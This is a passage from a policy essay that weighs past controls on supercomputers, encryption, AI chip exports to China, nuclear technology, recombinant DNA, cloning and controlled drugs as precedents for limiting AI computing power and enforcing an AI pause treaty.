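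GAO found that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, either because they were available worldwide or because governments had too few resources to control them. It also found that the study had not examined what countries of concern could do with the machines. After the 1996 change, the number of licences the government issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

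US law had a test for the first of these points, called foreign availability. GAO explains that a control fails the test if the restricted countries can freely buy enough goods of comparable quality elsewhere to make the control ineffective. A country's ability to build its own computers doesn't meet all the criteria. The distinction still matters for AI chips, because China makes its own but can't freely buy the equivalent of Nvidia's best from a third country.

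Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for the more basic reason that it controlled individual machines, while a country could buy many slower computers without a licence and link them into a faster one. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, accordingly came to define a high-performance computer as either a single supercomputer or a cluster of easily available workstations or PCs.

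GAO's auditors nevertheless called the government's decision to raise the limit again in 2002 "analytically weak", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. The State Department replied that clustering had made limits on supercomputers less effective. Officials had good reason to doubt that the old limit worked, but they hadn't shown what harm would follow from dropping it. By 2006, the government had replaced MTOPS with another unit, Weighted TeraFlops. GAO still complained, in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), that the president's justification didn't fully address what Congress had asked for.

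*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up to the Stanford study, sets out three premises that any such control depends on. There must be important military problems that people can't solve properly without these computers, hostile countries with the skill to work on those problems, and some feature of the computers that makes control possible.

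The first premise was always weak for nuclear weapons, because the United States designed its first hydrogen bombs with computers far slower than a 1990s PC. It is stronger for frontier AI, which nobody has trained without large amounts of computing. The third premise has also held up better, since a cluster of 100,000 AI chips is much harder to hide than a few dozen linked workstations. But this may not last, because ordinary computers outgrew the MTOPS limits. A laptop that does 10¹² operations per second runs at roughly five times the speed that required a licence in 2002.

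Nobody has shown whether the supercomputer controls stopped or seriously delayed a weapons programme, because the countries concerned don't publish accounts of how the controls affected their work.

### Encryption

Encryption controls affected ordinary people more directly, because they covered software that people ran at home. For most of the Cold War, the US government classed encryption products as munitions. By the early 1990s it usually let companies export mass-market programs only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. The government wanted to let American companies sell software abroad while ensuring that its spies could still read foreigners' messages.

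Because of US export rules, companies such as Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everybody else. The rules stopped law-abiding companies from exporting strong encryption, but they didn't keep it in the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, and readers overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

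In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach, a chip called Clipper that scrambled telephone calls but kept a way in for the police. It worked like this:

1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split the key in two and gave the halves to two different agencies.
2. Before a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary 80-bit key to scramble the conversation.
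3. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result along with the call, in what the designers called the law enforcement access field.
4. Police with a warrant could get both halves of the permanent key, use them to recover the temporary key, and listen.

The receiving chip would not work unless the access field passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, noticed that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer could try random strings until one passed, and the caller would then have strong encryption that the police couldn't break. Use of Clipper was voluntary, few people outside the government wanted a telephone that the police could decrypt, and the project had effectively ended by 1996.

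The Clipper chip is the closest precedent for the divided signing keys that engineers now propose for AI chips. Its failure doesn't show that those keys would fail, because its 16-bit check was a design mistake and buyers could choose other telephones. Buyers of AI chips would have much less choice under a rule that covered every advanced chip factory.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he would need an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The appeal court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case left no binding precedent on appeal. In 2000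 another appeal court did hold that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

The Bernstein case, which concerned export controls on encryption source code, matters for draft treaties, such as MIRI's, that would restrict research on algorithms. American researchers could argue that the government was licensing their speech. The argument is weaker for a model's weights, because the judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that scientists use source code to explain ideas to one another, and people don't read billions of parameters to learn a colleague's ideas. The argument doesn't help much against a limit on how many chips a company may own.

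By the late 1990s, US limits on exporting encryption had become hard to defend. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were willing to sell it. In January 2000 the government let American companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. It also let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

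The old rules caused harm long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that browsers and many websites still accepted weak keys from the 1990s, so an attacker could trick a modern browser into using one. Engineers had left the old code in place and forgotten about it. A restriction built into technology can therefore outlast the law behind it.

Police and intelligence agencies warned that strong encryption would protect terrorists and criminals, and it has. But it hasn't led to a global catastrophe in more than a quarter of a century, which counts against restricting encryption on those grounds. This is much weaker evidence about AI, because encryption can conceal a plot but doesn't supply the expertise to carry it out.

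### Chip controls on China

The controls on AI chips are a closer test of today's proposals, though they mainly aim to hold back China's military and its most advanced AI, not to prevent a loss of control of AI. They have also changed direction repeatedly.

| Date | Change in US rules | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China | Tighter |
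| October 2023 | Lower limits that catch slightly weakened chips and the RTX 4090 | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | Announcement that officials won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of H200-class chips to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries | Tighter |

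The first rule limited both a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia promptly designed versions for China with slower links but the same processing speed. The 2023 rule closed that gap by relying mainly on total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the 2023 limit of 4,800.

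The Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, was the most ambitious attempt to control where AI chips go. It would have let the United States' closest allies buy freely but capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it would also have controlled the weights of some AI models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally repealed it in November 2026, after 22 months in which it was never enforced.

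### The customer checks of January 2026

In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began judging each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the chip's total processing performance (TPP) to be below 21,000 and limits shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each batch. The buyer has to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the seller has to give the department a list of remote users with links to China and several other countries.

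These appear to be the checks that Scott Alexander cites in defence of Plan A as evidence that people already put up with more intrusive rules. They are weaker evidence than he suggests, because they apply to companies that want to sell chips to China or Macau and were a condition of relaxing restrictions. An American company buying chips for use in the United States didn't have to go through them.

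The January change also resembles the history of the MTOPS limits. Chips above 4,800 still needed a licence, but officials would now consider granting one for a chip more than four times as powerful. They justified this partly on commercial grounds. In the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, predicted that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem".

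The sales were small. HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* attributes this to difficult conditions and weak demand from Beijing, and reports that the US government takes a quarter of the proceeds. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia later told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

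### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. The 2023 rule banned exports to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention selling that company computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became leading importers of AI chips.

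The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. A company just below the limit, running the chips at 40% of their peak speed, would need a little over a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit is still about 47 times as high as the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

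The rule also deals with the problem that GAO raised in 2000. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading chips over several buildings. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them.

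WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside the export rules. The department now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rented chips all along, which is a significant expansion. Robin Hanson's prediction that regulators would have to cover more and more countries and companies looks fairly accurate here. In four years the controls grew from chips shipped to China to weaker chips, then to chips in other countries and the customers who rent them. So far, though, they have spread to more organisations with hundreds of chips and have hardly affected people with one or two.

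### How many chips got through

The US official in charge of export enforcement has confirmed that smuggling is happening, and Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* quotes a congresswoman who said 11 American officers check on buyers overseas. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median would be about 10% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. CNAS extrapolated from known cases, so the range depends heavily on how many cases it assumed were undetected.

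Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a firmer lower bound of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, based only on indictments and news investigations. Including undetected smuggling, its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At that median, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power for AI.

Trade records give a separate clue about smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* puts this at 1.5 million chips, assuming each draws 1,000 watts. The number would be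 lower if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and the rest of each server.

Smugglers already have practice at fooling inspectors. Tom's Hardware reports that prosecutors alleged in a March 2026 indictment that $510 million worth of servers sold to a buyer in Southeast Asia went on to China. The defendants allegedly hid this from auditors by replacing the missing servers with substitutes and moving the identification labels onto them.

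The 660,000 missing H100s are alarming for anyone hoping to enforce a treaty, because together, at 40% of their peak, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days. But inspectors had a much harder task under the export controls than they would under MIRI's agreement or Plan A. The Chinese government had no reason to help find the chips, whereas under a treaty it would have promised to register them and let foreign inspectors check. We know from this record that many chips get past one-sided controls, but not how well two-sided controls would work.

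### What the controls did to Chinese AI

US export controls on chips have probably reduced China's computing power a lot. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million chips to China, mostly versions it had weakened to comply with the rules. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a complete export ban in 2026, with no smuggling, would give the United States 31 times as much new AI computing power as China.

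Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the most advanced models, and they make some of the best open-weight ones. Smuggled chips, rented chips and good researchers partly explain this. American officials also accuse Chinese laboratories of training their models to imitate American ones, which would reduce the computing they need. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by HeadTopics, thinks Nvidia's chips still make the best work faster and easier but are no longer the only way to do it.

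Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. The gap might have closed completely, or Chinese companies might have put less effort into efficiency and produced models about as good as the ones they have now. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warns that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Huawei does expect its next AI chip in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, an international limit will be harder to enforce because there will be fewer and weaker choke points.

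### Tracking chips after they leave

By 4 December 2026, leaders in Congress had agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. None was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step up from the H200. Another, the Match Act, would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment and, if negotiation failed, extend American controls to their companies.

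The Chip Security Act resembles the hardware mechanisms in draft treaties. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips haven't gone to countries such as China. The checks could be signals from the chip, inspections, or merely statements from the companies involved, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

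*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill allows a year before the requirement begins and describes inspections only as "periodic". If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move or replace the evidence beforehand. This is a fair complaint, given the substitute servers in the March indictment.

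### A right to compute

Montana instead limited its government's power to restrict computing. Its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to own and use computers from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts use a very similar test for laws that restrict fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

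The Act still allows many restrictions. BillTrack50, which summarises state bills, lists public safety, fraud prevention and the protection of children from harmful synthetic content as interests that could justify one. The Act doesn't change intellectual property rights or federal law, so it couldn't stop Congress from approving an international limit on AI chips, and the federal ban on breaking digital locks, which Doctorow objects to, still applies in Montana. It also doesn't stop manufacturers from deciding which programs their customers may run.

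The word "lawful" is also a problem. If Montana's legislature made it a crime to train a model above a certain size, the state could argue that anyone training one was not using a computer for a lawful purpose. The clause doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed, though a court might reject it because it would let the legislature avoid the test whenever it liked.

Legislators also changed the bill's AI provisions. The earlier version, in Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, would have required anybody using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to be able to disable it. People worried about uncontrolled AI would probably have preferred that rule, but the final law replaced it with a requirement to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system (Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*,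 2025). The earlier version also accepted only public health or safety as a reason for restricting computing. The final law dropped that limit, which makes restrictions somewhat easier to justify.

Later in 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, published a model right-to-compute law. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio were among those who introduced their own proposals. Under such laws, a state or city might need strong evidence before it could require licenses for graphics cards or ban open-weight models on home computers. The laws would do little to limit the federal government, which runs the export controls and would have to carry out any treaty.

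### Pauses on new data centres

A company might also use a right-to-compute law to challenge a local ban on building data centres. In early 2026, legislators in New York, Georgia and several other states introduced bills for temporary statewide bans, and many towns and counties have considered or adopted pauses. AI safety campaigners want similar pauses, but most supporters of these ones are worried about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Some national politicians, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, also mention the dangers of AI.

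A county board that opposes a data centre might accept one that built its own power plant and paid for the roads, though that data centre would train the same model. Local pauses also leave existing chips running and don't limit what people do with them.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Much of the construction moved to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia, where Chinese companies now rent Nvidia chips. A pause in one American state would probably push construction into neighbouring states in the same way. A great many pauses at once could slow AI down a little by making sites scarcer and more expensive.

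### Computers at home

Gaming cards are the only household hardware that American chip controls have reached. The RTX 4090 has a total processing performance of about 5,300, just over the 2023 limit. Nvidia made a version for China with about a tenth fewer processing cores, which Chinese gamers bought instead, while gamers in most other countries noticed no change. The Chip Security Act could go further. As introduced in 2025, it covered export categories that include the fastest gaming cards. Depending on the final text and the checks the Commerce Department chose, a buyer in Germany could get a card that reports its location.

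These restrictions on household goods were side effects of rules aimed at foreign armies, and American officials often backed down when the restrictions got in the way of business. Companies wanted to sell computers, software and chips, and courts and journalists could challenge the government. A ban meant to prevent extinction would face the same pressures, but officials who believed in it would have a much stronger reason to resist them.

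Some governments have deliberately restricted home computers. Cuba didn't let shops sell them to ordinary citizens until 2008. North Korea has gone furthest, with a tablet called Woolim. German security researchers who examined it in 2016 found that it opened only files that the government had signed or that the same tablet had created. It also took screenshots during use, which owners could view but not delete. Doctorow warned in 2011 of controls much like these, which don't require advanced chips or AI.

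The North Korean dictatorship was more than 60 years old by then, so locked tablets didn't create it. They probably help it survive by making foreign films and news harder to share, though North Koreans still watch smuggled ones on other devices. No known dictatorship began with a limit on computing power. The more realistic danger is that a government that already wants to control what people read and say would find the locks useful, and a treaty requiring every computer to run only approved programs would give it a respectable reason to install them.

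## Comparisons with nuclear, biological and drug controls

Governments have controlled nuclear material, some kinds of biology and addictive drugs for decades. These controls are better evidence about lasting restrictions than limits on computers, which officials keep revising. The nuclear comparison is the most popular. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can reveal policies that wouldn't work for AI.

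### Nuclear weapons

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large industrial plants. Nuclear controls therefore work mainly by keeping track of the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that promise much as an auditor checks a bank:

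1. A country declares how much nuclear material it has at each site and reports every change.
2. Inspectors measure samples, and leave seals and cameras to watch the stores between visits.
3. They compare their results with the country's reports and investigate anything missing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Either amount is roughly enough for a first bomb. If the material could go almost straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within a month. These quantities have stayed the same for decades because they depend mostly on physics, whereas a limit on AI chips would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

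Inspectors can also miss what a country never declares. In the 1980s Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on the site Verfassungsblog, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. American protection explains part of this restraint.

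The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections cost only roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget, but enforcement has sometimes cost far more. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed. A treaty that allows attacks on suspected AI projects, as MIRI's draft does, would carry the same risk of acting on bad intelligence.

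The first plan for nuclear control, the Baruch Plan, was much more ambitious than the NPT. The United States presented it in 1946, and it would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz reports the argument that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation* points out that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Supporters of an AI treaty can probably expect something weaker than their drafts.

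Partial control might not be good enough for AI. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that most past technologies became riskier as people built more of them, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger everyone. Four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT, and most people still consider the treaty a success. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a treaty that let four countries build it would be a complete failure.

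### Nuclear power

Civil nuclear power is a better example of how ordinary regulation can hold back a useful technology. American companies need a licence to build and run a reactor. From about 1970, regulators demanded more and more safety features, while opponents fought projects in court. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight made plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Slower growth in electricity demand after 1973 also held nuclear power back, as did high interest rates, which hurt any project that took a decade to finish.

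In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No US reactor whose construction began after 1978 entered service until 2023.

Building fewer plants also slowed improvement. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would cut the cost almost in half, but an industry that stops building doesn't get those savings. AI Impacts thinks nuclear engineers missed many chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. Restrictions on selling AI might slow its development in the same way, though a company could keep improving a model without selling it.

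AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that resistance to nuclear power costs $1 billion to $10 billion and leads to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Many of these deaths come from burning coal instead. Regulators had little reason to weigh them, because the public blames regulators for an accident at a plant they approved but hardly ever for blocking one.

In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger uses this history to argue against Matthew Barnett's claim that a long pause on AI would probably need a global police state. He imagines telling somebody in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. (He admits this isn't quite fair, since companies finished plants they had already started, one of them in 2016.) That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government. Instead,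 building plants became uneconomic while the rest of the economy kept growing. Research slowed abroad too, and countries that build reactors today still use types developed before 1970.

Heninger is right that a country can suppress an industry without becoming a dictatorship. But a nuclear plant costs billions of dollars, and its owner can't secretly sell the electricity. A large AI company is in a similar position because it needs data centres, investors and customers, while somebody training a small model at home needs none of these. One of Heninger's readers complained that his list left out failed bans, and suggested that these mostly concerned things people could make undetected with limited resources.

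### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some worried that a modified gut bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until a conference could discuss them, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

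The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with guidelines that matched the precautions to the danger. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets, filtered air, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scher and colleagues note that the guidelines still prohibited certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs or DNA that contained toxin genes. The US government made the guidelines binding conditions for research grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

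The delay cost little. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin, which reached American patients in 1982.

Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for a short pause on AI, but biologists had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and no industry yet stood to lose money. Researchers could also study the danger on a small scale by checking whether weakened bacteria survived in the gut. Tests on a small AI model are much less useful for predicting how a larger one will behave. Asilomar also dealt with accidents and offered no protection against a government that wanted to make weapons.

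The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. An anthrax leak from one of its plants killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the government blamed tainted meat. Most countries seem to have complied with the convention, perhaps because they saw little military use for such weapons. Barnett and Scher warn that bans of this kind have often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful right up to the point at which its development has to stop.

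### Cloning and edited embryos

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned human cloning, and many also forbid germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that any resulting child can pass on. Nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a human. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

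Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it striking that countries have no explicit agreement against genetically modifying humans, yet avoid it even though it could make them more competitive. No international body inspects fertility clinics to enforce this. Doctors and scientists would lose their careers if they broke the norm, and most of them agree with it.

The temptation to edit human embryos is also weaker than it might seem. A government that used editing to make its citizens more intelligent would have to wait 20 years for them to grow up, and nobody yet knows how to do it safely. Parents who carry a serious inherited disease can usually test several embryos and choose a healthy one, so the ban on editing has probably prevented few families from having a healthy child so far. By contrast, a country that trained a better AI would benefit within months. Norms among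 AI researchers might still help, but they would have to overcome much stronger financial incentives.

### Medicines and illegal drugs

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares Plan A's rules for AI chips with American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories have to register and accept inspections. Pharmacies also have to register, and prove that their supplies are hard to steal. Each sale to a patient goes into a database that every doctor in the state can consult.

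Alexander points out that a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and that companies keep introducing new versions of controlled stimulants. Doctors and patients face paperwork, arguments with pharmacists and occasional severe shortages. But people who have nothing to do with these medicines hardly notice the rules, and nobody would call the result a police state.

The comparison with drug controls works well for factories and dealers. AI chips come from fewer and larger companies than medicines do, so inspectors would have less to check. Shortages of controlled drugs are a useful warning, because a hospital or university might wait months for chips if officials misjudged demand.

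Registration doesn't guarantee good behaviour. From 2006 to 2012, registered American companies distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, many of which ended up with addicts and dealers. The companies had reported their shipments to the Drug Enforcement Administration, so officials had records of pharmacies in small towns ordering millions of pills, but they acted much too slowly. A register of AI chips would do just as little good if nobody investigated strange orders, or if the government wanted the industry to keep growing.

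Controls are harder to enforce and do more harm when the object is small and many people want it. Police enforcing a drug ban have to search people and homes because a user can hide a year's supply in a drawer. Alexander himself blames the cocaine ban for no-knock raids, street searches, Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries. American police made about 1.5 million drug arrests in 2019, most of them for possession, and cocaine was still easy to buy.

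Cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine is a closer parallel to gaming cards, since most buyers want it for a harmless purpose, but it can also be used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006 Americans have had to show identification to buy it, sign a logbook and stay within a monthly limit. Small home laboratories became less common, at least at first. Large Mexican producers then switched to a recipe that didn't need pseudoephedrine, and methamphetamine became purer and cheaper. A similar limit on gaming cards might stop amateurs from assembling a cluster, but more capable groups could get around it with better algorithms or rented chips.

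Software is harder to control than any drug. Cocaine gets used up, so users have to keep buying it, and police can trace the supply. A person who has downloaded an AI model can use it forever and give perfect copies to anyone. Free copying would at least remove the profit that funds cartels. A ban on possessing open-weight models would probably resemble the fight against pirated films, in which millions of people broke the law and very few went to prison. But if a government thought one copy could help kill millions of people, it would have a reason to search computers as aggressively as it has searched for drugs.

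### The cases side by side

The table rates each technology on features that make a restriction easier or harder to maintain. The ratings are rough judgements. For medicines, they cover both legal and illegal trade.

| Technology | Scarce input? | Visible production? | Lawful users | Reward for cheating | Ease of copying | Later lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Nine countries, five of them under the NPT | High for a threatened country | Hard | No |
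| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Operators in about 30 countries | Low | Hard | In some countries |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | No | No | A small number of laboratories | Moderate | Easy for specialists | Yes, within a year |
| Human cloning and germline editing | No | Not until a child is born | Almost none | Low and slow to arrive | Moderate | No |
| Controlled medicines | Sometimes | Legal factories only | Tens of millions of patients | High | Moderate | Rarely, except for cannabis |
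| AI data centres | Yes | Yes, if large | Thousands of companies and institutions | Very high | Hard for the building, easy for the models | Export limits have moved both ways |
| Household computers | No | Not when people use them at home | Billions of people | Low for most owners, high for a few | Very easy for software | Usually, as hardware improved |

Large data centres have the two features that make nuclear controls possible: a scarce input and production that is hard to hide. But cheating would be more profitable than with nuclear weapons, which are expensive and earn nothing, and a thief could copy a finished AI model. Nuclear accounting is therefore well suited to finding the chips but poorly suited to controlling AI models already made with them. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) similarly thinks the nuclear approach could suit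 risky AI that requires substantial resources and physical assets inspectors can monitor.

For AI that is risky but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as a model. That makes sense for research on algorithms, where a few thousand specialists might follow shared rules because their employers and journals expected it. It makes less sense for the general public, since a teenager with a gaming card doesn't depend on research grants or journals.

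Controls on the legal medicine trade are the best guide to regulating AI chip sales, where the government needs to know the seller, the buyer and any later buyer. Gaming graphics cards are closer to pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be made into methamphetamine. Restrictions on the programs people run at home most resemble bans on drugs and on copying films, and neither ban gives much reason to think that such a restriction would keep a dangerous program away from a determined group.

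### Which moratoriums end

Barnett divides moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become indefinite bans. In the first group he puts the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, a partial US halt to consumer genetic screening in 2013, and a 2014 US pause on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In the second he puts the bans on human cloning, germline editing and above-ground nuclear tests.

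Several of these cases don't fit the division neatly. The US government resumed funding for the virus experiments in 2017, then suspended funding for the most dangerous ones again in May 2025. The pause on nuclear tests began in 1958 and included underground tests. It ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. The two countries agreed to a lasting ban by treaty two years later, but only after narrowing it to allow underground tests.

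Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 is Barnett's main example of a temporary measure that became permanent, but Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power. A 2002 law set limits that would have closed the plants by the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in late 2010, and after the Fukushima accident it suspended the extension and then dropped it. The last three plants closed in April 2023, close to the original schedule. The moratorium gave a large and well-organised movement, which had been campaigning since the 1970s, the chance to get the extension reversed. An AI accident during a pause could have the same effect if a similar movement existed by then.

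Other temporary rules have lasted because legislators or member states renewed them. Since 2015 the US Congress has used the yearly budget to stop regulators from considering trials of edited embryos. The NPT's members had to decide after 25 years whether to continue the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Governments have also reversed bans that looked permanent. In a 1980 referendum, Swedish voters chose to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 parliament voted to allow new reactors at existing sites. Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in 2025. A democracy can keep an indefinite ban for decades and still end it when voters want cheaper electricity or worry more about something else.

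The recombinant DNA moratorium had a planned conference to end it and a practical way to make the work safer. A pause on AI could easily have an end date, but nobody knows whether there would be a practical way to make AI development safer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none gives specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly explain how one country can leave.

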